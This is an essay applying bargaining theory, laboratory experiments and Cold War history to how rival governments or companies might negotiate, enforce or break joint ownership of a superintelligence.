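A race is already a lottery for control, but it carries a higher risk of catastrophe for everyone than an agreed lottery would. However cautious a party is, it gains from the agreed lottery as long as it would rather accept its odds of winning control than suffer a catastrophe.

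But the loser would have to honour the result. Fearon (1998) observes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that state power can become effectively indivisible in a civil war, because a faction that gains it may be able to cripple its opponents permanently. Control of an AI would be indivisible for the same reason if whoever ran the computers could rewrite the priority weights. This would be a commitment problem, which finer weights wouldn't solve.

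### Holding out for better terms

Talks can stall even when neither side has secrets. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states must agree on one of two deals before they can start cooperating. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. They hold out until one gives in, and the delay hurts them both. Once they have a deal, each enforces it by threatening to end cooperation for good if the other cheats, as in the RAND study.

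If the states care a lot about the future, that threat is strong and the deal is easier to enforce. Political scientists had usually taken this as good news for cooperation. But the same patience makes the better deal more valuable and the wait less painful, so both states bargain harder. If the states don't settle immediately, the average wait is

$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)]}$$

Here $x$ is what the first state gets each year from the deal it prefers, and $y$ is what it gets from the other deal. The second state gets $1-x$ or $1-y$. The yearly costs of having no deal are $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $r$ is the rate at which the states discount the future.

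In Fearon's example, both states gain from either deal compared with having no deal, but each gains 20 percent more from the deal it prefers ($x=1$, $y=0$, and both costs are 5). At a discount rate of 10 percent, the average wait for a deal is a year. By the same formula, it is two years at 5 percent and five years at 2 percent. These waits are for the slowest equilibria, and in others one state may give in at once. Fearon also gives a version in which each state knows only its own cost of delay. States with lower costs hold out longer, and halving the discount rate still doubles the average wait.

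Holding out for better terms is a serious problem for joint ownership of a superintelligence, because the first settlement might last indefinitely. A few points of priority weight could seem worth years of argument. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, so the owners might agree faster on weights that expire after a year or two. But they would also have less reason to keep to a short agreement. The talks also face a deadline, since the race may end before the owners agree.

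The early Cold War is Fearon's main case. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to back down first. An American government that thought China would run short of advanced chips could reason the same way.

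The model's biggest simplification is allowing only two deals. If the states could propose any division and had no secrets, standard theory predicts an immediate settlement. If they do have secrets, long standoffs can return, because a strong party may delay to prove its strength.

Fearon also reviews studies of real negotiations and finds that diplomats argue far more about terms than about cheating. This finding could be misleading, because states that expect cheating may never begin serious talks, and historians then have no negotiations to study in those cases.

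### What happens when people bargain in a laboratory

Experiments can test whether people reach deals when the surplus is certain. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had 288 students in Munich bargain in pairs over a prize of 549 points, worth about 11 euros. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners. If a pair failed to agree, they fought a contest in which each bought units of effort. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total effort, and the loser got nothing but still paid for the effort they had bought.

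The experimenters varied the balance of power by changing the price of effort. In some sessions the two players were nearly equal, paying 4 and 5 points a unit, and in others they paid 2 and 7. Both players knew both prices. In theory, a contest was worth 169 and 108 points to the nearly equal players, and 332 and 27 to the unequal ones, so a deal could always make both better off.

Half the students could only accept or reject a proposed division of the prize, which gave each player their theoretical payoff from the contest plus half the surplus. That came to 305 and 244 points for the nearly equal players and 427 and 122 for the unequal ones. In the other half, each player named a demand, and the pair fought if their demands added up to more than the prize. Conflict was common in every group.

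| Share of pairs that fought | Proposed division | Players named demands |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal power | 33.6% | 26.9% |
| Very unequal power | 35.9% | 53.2% |

Unequal power made no significant difference when players had a proposal to consider, but it doubled the rate of conflict when they chose their own demands. Nearly equal players could ask for half, and 46 percent of those pairs split the prize evenly, compared with fewer than 1 percent of unequal pairs. When unequal players agreed, the stronger one received an average of 312 points, slightly less than the 318 it averaged from fighting. The weaker one averaged 178, compared with 3 from fighting. The weaker players therefore got all the gains from agreement, and the stronger ones had little reason to care whether talks succeeded.

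The players knew each other's costs, so hidden strength can't explain these fights. Herbst and colleagues suggest that many players cared about who came out ahead. Weaker players rejected the proposed division about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for stronger players. A weaker player who accepted was sure to come second, but fighting gave them a small chance of coming first. Players also seem to have disagreed about what was fair, which is another kind of private information.

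Earlier experiments point the same way, though their designs differ. Herbst and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Roth and Murnighan in which 17 percent of pairs failed to agree even though they could talk freely and knew each other's valuations. In another experiment, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, equally strong players who had just won a contest as allies fought 24 percent of the time when offered an equal split, but 55 percent of the time when offered a 70–30 split. Sieberg and others had players alternate offers and found no clear link between unequal power and early agreement.

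The percentages don't transfer to states or firms, because the students played for small sums, could not talk or make counteroffers, and had no voters or shareholders to answer to. Real talks might go better, since diplomats can take months to explore terms, but they might also go worse. The students' theoretical fallbacks added up to between 51 and 65 percent of the prize, compared with 78 percent in the earlier worked example, so they had relatively more to gain from a deal. They also switched between the strong and weak roles, which probably made it easier to accept a small share. Weaker players rejected fewer proposals in later rounds, but two governments negotiating over a superintelligence may not get 30 tries.

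Rivals may find it harder to agree on how to divide ownership when they are unequal. The three leading American AI companies are close enough that an equal split would be an obvious place to start. The United States and China have no such starting point. China might find it humiliating to accept a share that reflected its current position, and the United States might see little benefit in offering more.

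### Mediators, payments and disclosure

The proposed division in the Munich experiment was a simple form of mediation. It reduced conflict by about 17 percentage points when power was very unequal. When power was nearly equal, it seems to have increased conflict by about 7 points, though that result is statistically weaker. Near-equals may therefore do better without a mediator.

The proposed division also has to match the players' relative strength. When the experimenters offered nearly equal players a 427–122 division, the weaker ones rejected it 62 percent of the time. When they offered very unequal players 305–244, the stronger ones rejected it 45 percent of the time. Even when offered an equal division, 37 percent of nearly equal pairs fought.

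Advice alone did little to prevent fights. When players saw the proposed division as a suggestion but still named their own demands, 51 percent of unequal pairs fought, compared with 53 percent without the suggestion. A mediator between AI developers would face a harder task. The experimenters knew exactly how strong each player was, but a real mediator would have to ask the developers about their strength, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too. Yang and Nyarko's AI go-between offers little evidence about preventing breakdowns because it stepped in only after the parties had reached a deal.

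There is some direct evidence that side payments can help avoid conflict. Herbst and colleagues describe experiments by Kimbrough and Sheremeta in which one player could pay the other to avoid a fight. Players used the payments, and larger ones made conflict less likely. A leading state could offer a weaker partner chips or trade concessions in return for accepting a smaller say over the system. But it would still have to guess how much would be enough, and it might gamble on a low offer, as A did.

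Money from outside can overcome that problem. In the example with fallbacks between 25 and 65, a subsidy averaging 6.7 would secure every worthwhile deal. Countries that couldn't build a superintelligence but would suffer in a catastrophe might find that cheap. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by McAfee that trade can be efficient when the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party will cover any imbalance in the payments. This evidence is theoretical. The sponsor would also need to be sure that the parties weren't inventing a dispute to collect the money.

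Disclosure addresses the cause more directly. If A could verify B's fallback in the opening example, A would offer 28 or 49 as needed, and the talks would always succeed. But an inspection may reveal more than the inspected party wants to show. The Soviet Union refused American inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy, and Khrushchev rejected an American envoy's assurance that they wouldn't.

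The superpowers made progress on arms control when they could check on each other from a distance. Each could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests, which made the 1963 test ban practical, and reconnaissance satellites allowed them to negotiate missile limits without inspectors on the ground. For AI, an outside evaluator could perhaps test an unreleased model and report its scores without revealing how the developer trained it. The scores would show how capable the model was, but not how badly a government wanted a system of its own, and they would not settle which side should give way. Once satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem, the main obstacle to the 1972 missile agreement was a dispute over which weapons to count and which side would back down.

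## Does time pressure make a deal more or less likely?

The talks behind the 1972 missile agreement lasted two and a half years, and both superpowers kept building weapons throughout. Two AI developers may not have that long. Whether time pressure makes a deal between them more or less likely depends on its source. They may face a fixed deadline, after which no deal is possible. The gains from a deal may shrink while they talk, because a joint project earns nothing until they sign. Or each may keep building its own system during the talks, which changes what joining is worth.

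### Deadlines

Negotiators tend to use whatever time they have. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. It also cites 1988 laboratory work by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, who found that deals bunched near the deadline under a wide range of conditions, even when their terms varied a lot.

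Delay does no harm if the parties still reach a deal, but often they don't. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs in 2014 and 2015 over how to divide a salary budget between two imaginary department heads. One student in each pair had done better on a quiz and could point to a precedent that gave the better performer two-thirds. The other could argue for an equal split. A pair that missed the deadline got nothing.

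When student pairs had ten minutes to talk, 4.5 percent failed to agree, compared with 31.4 percent of pairs with 90 seconds and 38.1 percent with 45 seconds. Pairs with 90 seconds still had time to exchange about five proposals on average, compared with eleven or twelve for pairs with ten minutes. Opening proposals were about equally far apart in these two groups, and better performers who got a deal received about 60 percent of the budget in both. But 73 percent of the deals in the 90-second group came in the last tenth of the time, compared with 41 percent in the ten-minute group, so many pairs probably ran out of time to close the gap. There is weaker evidence that the short deadline raised the failure rate more when opening proposals were far apart, as those of the United States and China probably would be.

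Most of the older studies, largely by psychologists, are more encouraging because they found that people concede more when time is short. In a 2003 experiment by Sutter, Kocher and Strauss, people in a hurry rejected about 60 percent of take-it-or-leave-it offers and the rest rejected about 20 percent, but the difference disappeared once they had played several times.

A deadline can also change who gets the better terms. In an experiment by Gneezy and his co-authors, a proposer offered another player a share of 25 tokens and raised the offer until the other player accepted or the proposer gave up. Without a deadline, a purely selfish proposer should keep raising the offer until only one token is left to keep, since one token is better than none. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, which the other player should accept for the same reason. The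 actual results were much less extreme, but they moved in the predicted direction. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens with no deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute.

A leading developer could try the same thing by making a final offer just before it starts a decisive training run, but it might well leave too little time for a reply. In the experiment in *Ultimatum Deadlines*, proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. The paper's model implies that a proposer who is unsure of the other side's situation should usually allow more time, unless the uncertainty is very large.

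Nobody knows when an AI race will end, and in theory this uncertainty could help rivals reach a deal sooner. Deals may come at the last minute because both sides overrate their bargaining power and each waits for the other to give in. If the deadline is random and the parties can make offers often, this reason for delay disappears, because any day of waiting could be the last. Secret deadlines are much worse for reaching an early deal, as when each company knows when its own money will run out but not when its rival's will. A company that makes a reasonable offer then suggests that it is short of time, so in one model neither company offers anything until the first deadline arrives, and the company that faces it concedes everything.

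### What patience is worth

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining over a shrinking prize. Two parties, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide the prize, and either can refuse the other's proposal and make its own in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the prize's value to A by $\delta_A$ and its value to B by $\delta_B$. These discount factors are below 1 and are higher for a more patient party.

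Let $x$ be the share A keeps when it makes the offer, and $y$ the share B keeps when B makes it. B will accept the $1-x$ that A leaves it if this is worth at least as much as waiting a round and getting $y$. A has no reason to offer more than that, and the same reasoning applies when B makes the offer, so

$$1-x=\delta_B\,y \qquad 1-y=\delta_A\,x$$

Solving these gives A's share when it goes first:

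$$x=\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets about 53 percent, 3 points more than half, because it makes the first offer. If A's factor rises to 0.95 and B's stays at 0.9, A's share rises to 69 percent. Dividing the surplus of 20 from the earlier worked example this way would give A 13.8 and B 6.2.

B accepts in the first round, so the prize never shrinks. Time pressure affects the terms of the deal but not whether there is one. The parties can propose any division, unlike the states in Fearon's 1998 model. Each also knows exactly how patient the other is, which two rival developers would not know.

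Experimenters often simulate what bargainers lose by delaying by cutting the prize between rounds, which *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* calls the canonical method. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky found in 2005 that a shrinking prize led people to agree earlier. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that when one player was more patient than the other, learning and fairness affected the outcome as well as rational calculation. The players' behaviour fitted a model in which people are inclined to refuse unequal offers. An impatient government may therefore reject the poor terms that, in theory, its impatience would lead it to accept.

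Patience here means being able to wait. A company that is borrowing heavily to build data centres can't wait long, and neither can a president who wants a deal before leaving office. A party that fears a catastrophe more than its rival does may also have to settle for less.

### Building during the talks

The United States began deploying missiles with several independently targeted warheads in 1970, while it was negotiating missile limits with the Soviet Union. An earlier agreement might have prevented this deployment, but the two sides did not sign one until 1972. That agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union later deployed multiple warheads too.

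In the worked example, a joint project was worth 90 and the fallbacks totalled 70. Suppose each month of separate building raises the joint project's chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because the partners inherit two hastily built systems and have less time to make a shared one safe. The fallbacks stay the same because their values are already based on a race that runs to the end.

| Months of talks | Joint project | Combined fallbacks | Surplus |
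|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 4 | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| 8 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 12 | 66 | 70 | −4 |

The surplus from a deal is gone after ten months, so a deal signed after a year can't benefit both sides. If A and B expect the talks to take a year, they have no reason to start. If the talks also lower each side's payoff by 3 and the two sides split the surplus evenly, they have to finish within seven months to gain from the deal.

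The loss of 2 a month is an invented figure, but building separately can use up a surplus in other ways. Each side spends money that joining would have saved, and engineers may make the two systems so different that combining them is no longer worthwhile.

In principle, a shrinking surplus should make A and B hurry, as it does in Rubinstein's model. The shrinkage prevents a deal only if something else slows them down, such as bluffing or holding out for better terms. One party may profit from the delay. Suppose B slows its own work as a gesture of good faith and A doesn't, so that A's chance of winning a race rises by 2 points a month while the surplus falls as before. With an even split of the surplus, A would get 52 and B 38 if they signed immediately. After eight months, A would get 55.2 and B only 18.8, so A would gain from stalling even though their combined payoff would fall by 16.

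### How long do agreements take?

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

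Major agreements have usually taken more than a year to negotiate. The times in the table run from the start of formal talks, with two exceptions: the Iran deal is timed from the interim accord of 2013, and the space station from President Reagan's 1984 invitation to other countries.

| Agreement | Months to reach | Time-horizon doublings at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| New START nuclear treaty, 2010 | about 12 | 3 |
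| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 20 | 5 to 6 |
| US–Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | 30 | 8 |
| Space station agreement, 1988 | 56 | 15 to 16 |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 57 | 16 |

Eight doublings would turn a 27-hour horizon into more than three years of full-time human work. The international fusion reactor ITER took 21 years to go from a 1985 summit to a signed agreement. The table leaves out talks that never produced anything.

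Diplomats can also work quickly when they want to. After years of argument about inspections, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the test ban in under two weeks in Moscow by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor. Developers who couldn't agree on every use of a shared system might likewise leave out the most disputed ones, though they could hardly avoid deciding who controls it.

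METR's figures are limited by their tasks, which come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and are tidier than most real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

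Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on time horizons, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations of METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would equal about 18 months of progress, which would give negotiators useful extra time but not decades. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

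Progress also appears to be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. If this continues, capabilities may advance more during each month of talks than during the month before.

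A model can get much better at programming without making a joint project any less attractive, so a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a smaller surplus. But the comparison with past treaties holds even if METR's estimate is far off. If the doubling time were twice as long as METR estimates, time horizons would still grow about 18-fold during talks as long as those that ended in 1972.

### Sign early or wait?

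Nick Bostrom described a dilemma about the timing of a deal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Before anyone knows who will lead, each party may favour a collaboration that shares the benefits, because it could fall behind. As superintelligence gets closer, the front-runner has less reason to share. But a large collaboration is hard to organise early, before governments take superintelligence seriously.

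Goldstein and Salib's argument about cautious near-equals supports signing before one party takes a clear lead, while an equal split is still easy to defend. But while it is unclear who will lead, both sides may expect to win. A and B couldn't agree when they put their own chances of winning at 0.8 and 0.6, and a year of evidence about who was ahead might have brought those estimates closer together.

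Cost is another argument for starting soon. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note, proposes a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It projects that the largest training run will cost \$1 trillion by the end of the decade and suggests that governments might find it hard to put that much, let alone ten times more, into a single project. A joint project that started earlier could gain a clear lead for less money.

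Forethought also gives the best argument for expecting a deal to come late. If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they think AI could soon start improving itself very quickly, they will accept much larger costs, and other countries will be more willing to take extreme measures to avoid being left out. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

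Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects the important decision to come late. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he discusses a president who decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal with China. The deal, "Plan A", would slow AI development and make research transparent but leave each country to regulate its own companies, so it is a form of pacing. His team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. His own median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so a president who took office in January 2029 could easily be too late.

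Waiting has value if the parties learn something from it. *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) studies negotiations in which delay reduces the parties' payoffs but can produce information that leads to a better decision. In the worked example, suppose an accident convinced both A and B that the risk of catastrophe in a race was 40 percent instead of 30. The surplus would rise by 10, enough to make up for five months of lost time. But if the accident made the joint project look equally dangerous, they would have lost the time without gaining anything.

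The parties could try to get both advantages by agreeing on shares early and starting the joint project only when certain warning signs appear. But whoever is ahead by then may no longer want to honour the shares. This problem arises in any agreement when one side becomes stronger after signing.

### Ways to save time

Lawyers and officials can draft terms before any government asks for them. Forethought includes a plain-English treaty in its note because a sudden event could make leaders want an international project quickly. If a ready draft saved three months of talks, it would preserve 6 points of surplus in the worked example. A draft would be less useful in a dispute over how to divide the shares, since the parties can argue about that indefinitely even when the rest of the treaty is finished.

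A small founding group is quicker to assemble. Forethought suggests nine countries: the United States, four close intelligence partners and four countries essential to making advanced chips. The other eight might form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States as a bloc. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Leaving China out at first saves time by putting off the hardest negotiation, but the race with China would continue unless China accepted terms it had no part in writing.

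An interim agreement lets the parties start work before they have settled everything. Forethought takes the idea from Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began in 1964 under temporary terms. Forethought's draft would let members put off permanent arrangements until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. This delay could hurt the smaller members, because the project might by then have built a superintelligence under the interim rules, and the member with the most control over it would have little need to compromise.

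A freeze on separate building would stop the surplus from shrinking. If A and B together lost 1 a month because the freeze delayed their benefits, a year of talks would still leave them a surplus of 8. Iran agreed to a similar freeze in November 2013, suspending its most sensitive nuclear work in return for limited relief from sanctions. The negotiators missed deadlines in July and November 2014 but reached a deal in July 2015. The missed deadlines would have been much more dangerous without the freeze. But the freeze also gave the negotiators less reason to hurry, and a party that was happy with it could have tried to make it last.

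Rivals would first have to negotiate the freeze. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. He believes China's progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one would also slow the other. He also expects any workable deal to resemble Allied planning in the Second World War more than a single treaty. American and Soviet staff worked out details continuously then, while their governments still distrusted each other. A similar arrangement would let officials settle easy questions without waiting for the hard ones.

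A freeze also has to cover more than training. If companies kept adding chips while they held back their models, a breakdown in the talks would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo proposes that the parties agree in advance to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. That would remove much of the reward for using the talks to prepare for a faster race, but each side would have to let the other check what it had built.

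## What stops an owner from cheating or taking over?

Rivals need to keep checking on each other after they sign, because a deal that suits both at first may later stop suiting one of them. In the worked example, a race for a prize of 100 carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, so at even odds of winning, A and B each expect 35 from racing. They agree to split a joint project worth 90 evenly, so each expects 45. If A's chance of winning a race later rises to 70 percent, it would expect 49 from racing and do better by leaving.

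This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both parties today fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A may not even have to leave the project. B's fallback has dropped to 21, so B would accept worse terms to keep A in, and an even split of the surplus would now give A 59 and B 31. But B could have expected 35 from racing at the start, so it won't join if it sees the change coming.

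### How large a shift a deal can survive

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out when a shift in power makes a deal impossible even though the parties have no secrets. A can promise B anything when they sign, but B should count only on what A will still be willing to give once it is stronger. With a fallback of 49, A would leave B at most 41. That is more than the 35 B expects from racing now, so a deal is still possible if A doesn't press its advantage too far. If A's chance of winning were going to rise to 0.8, its fallback would be 56 and B could count on no more than 34, so B would rather race now.

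In general, bargaining breaks down if

$$\delta M_A(t+1)-M_A(t) > W-[M_A(t)+M_B(t)]$$

Here $M_A(t)$ is what A can secure at time $t$ by breaking with B, $M_B(t)$ is the same for B, $W$ is the value of everything they have to divide, and $\delta$ is a discount factor. The left side is the growth in A's power over one period, and the right side is the surplus. Without discounting, a rise to 0.7 adds 14 to A's fallback, which is less than the surplus of 20, and a rise to 0.8 adds 21, which is more.

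The states in Powell's model receive income every period, so the one that is about to get stronger can pay its partner in advance. A could likewise give B chips or money at signing. If A instead agrees to pay after it gets stronger, B has only a promise that A could break.

A first-mover advantage can also ruin a deal. Suppose whichever owner breaks away first has a 65 percent chance of winning the race that follows. Leaving first is then worth 45.5, slightly more than staying. Changing the split would not help, because each owner would need at least 45.5 to stay, and the total of 91 is more than they have to divide.

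Joining can shift power, for instance if B closes its own laboratories and sends its engineers to A's. Powell discusses a similar problem in disputes over territory, where giving up a mountain pass weakens a state in the next dispute. In a model by Fearon, states never fight over such concessions if each one shifts power only slightly, although the side making the demands takes the whole surplus. A sharp shift can cause a war. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of what is at stake, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least $d/(1-d)$ for this to happen. A race destroys 20 of the 90 in the example, so the jump would have to be at least about 0.29, which would raise A's chance from 0.5 to 0.79.

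Owners could therefore merge in stages, one research programme at a time, and keep each stage well below that limit. This might hold the project together, but it wouldn't protect B's half, because A could ask for slightly better terms after every stage.

### Three ways to break the deal

An owner could run a secret parallel project, keeping its share of the joint one while it tries to win the whole prize. Suppose A's secret project is sure to win unless B finds it. It is then worth 70, allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If B does find it, the partnership ends and the two race at even odds. Cheating pays unless B has at least a 71 percent chance of finding the project. If the secret work gives A enough of a head start to raise its fallback to 42, B needs an 89 percent chance. (Hidden progress also made restraint harder to sustain between separate firms.)

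The country that hosts the computers could seize them. Suppose A is the host, a successful seizure gives it the whole 90, and a failed one leads to a race at even odds. A then gains from trying if its chance of success is above about 18 percent. Raising A's share from 45 to 55 would raise that threshold to about 36 percent, but it would leave B with 35, which is no more than its fallback.

An owner could also leave openly and use what it has learned. A would gain from this once its chance of winning alone passed 64 percent. Better detection wouldn't help B, since A wouldn't be hiding anything.

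A government may break a deal even when keeping it would be better for the country. Powell describes leaders who choose war because winning would improve their chances of staying in office, although a settlement would leave the country with more. For the same reason, a leader might seize a jointly owned superintelligence to hold on to power, no matter how generous the country's share was.

### How Britain lost its place in the bomb project

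Britain was the first country to start a concerted atomic bomb programme, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). It needed its resources more urgently elsewhere during the war, so it eventually paused the programme and moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner. Cooperation had already broken down once by February 1943. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* from that year's Washington conference includes messages in which Churchill reminds the White House about reciprocity and asks for the joint work to resume.

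Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other. Neither would use it against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain's position was weaker than the consent clauses suggest. The two countries agreed not to duplicate large plants, and the expensive ones were in the United States. Scientists would exchange research freely, but they would share plant designs only as far as the project needed them. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

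In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. In November 1945 Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo by Arneson, describes how that promise broke down. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to the information because it had voluntarily given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build a reactor.

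In August 1946 the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which sharply restricted what the government could tell other countries. Roosevelt had approved the Quebec Agreement, but it did not bind Congress. Powell gives a similar example of a commitment problem, which is that one Congress cannot bind the next.

Britain still had some leverage, because the allies had agreed in July 1946 to split new uranium ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The Americans reopened talks in late 1947, and a new arrangement in January 1948 gave them most of the available ore. In return, Britain got cooperation in nine areas of research, though the United States shared less than Britain wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. Britain tested its own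 bomb in 1952.

The United States acted much like a host taking over a joint project, but it didn't need to seize anything because the plants were already on its soil and it could stop sharing. Britain had let its own fallback shrink, and the ore was the only thing it controlled that the Americans badly needed.

It is harder to say how far the Americans acted in bad faith. One of their stated reasons was that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war. Another was that a new atomic agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations and could disrupt talks there on international control. Arneson, an American official writing for colleagues, reports the second reason without questioning it. But Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. If so, concern about disrupting the talks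 can't have mattered much for long.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States had meanwhile considered giving up its atomic monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, produced in March 1946 by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The report judged that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its own bombs and plants in stages.

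Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step and swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. He also left mining and refining to private companies. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. According to OSTI, a US Department of Energy office, Gromyko wanted to consider controls only after the ban was in force. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

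Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have shifted power towards itself before it had to give up much. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check what the Soviets were doing.

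Wallace also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, since the other powers could go to war with a violator even if it vetoed the decision. The veto matters more in a joint AI project because the owners could have milder punishments, such as switching the system off, and these would do little to deter an owner that could veto them.

Inspection was probably the hardest problem. American officials wanted enough access to be sure the Soviets couldn't surprise them, while the Soviets saw letting in so many foreigners as a basic danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement could have satisfied both. The Soviet position softened a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, which would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow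 had a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Neither government was eager for a deal. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a deterrent to the larger Soviet army and expected to be its only owners for years. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb, and in the meantime he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. The first Soviet test, in 1949, came sooner than most American planners expected, so going without a deal had been a weaker option for the United States than they thought.

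Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as propaganda, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe describe mixed motives, including Baruch's vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated. Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt would have done better had he lived. Zaidi and Dafoe think he would probably have acted differently, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate than Roosevelt had been at the end.

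Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which could have been enough on its own. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is one participant's hindsight, but the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb supports it.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why inspection has caused so much trouble. Inspection has to be good enough at finding violations to deter them, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their own side would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the agreement. In the example of the secret project, B needs at least a 71 percent chance of finding it. But if what B's inspectors learn raises B's chance of winning a race above 64 percent, B itself will leave. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no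 deal is possible.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it how to get past his guards. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

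Countries have sometimes avoided the dilemma by limiting weapons they could count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were.

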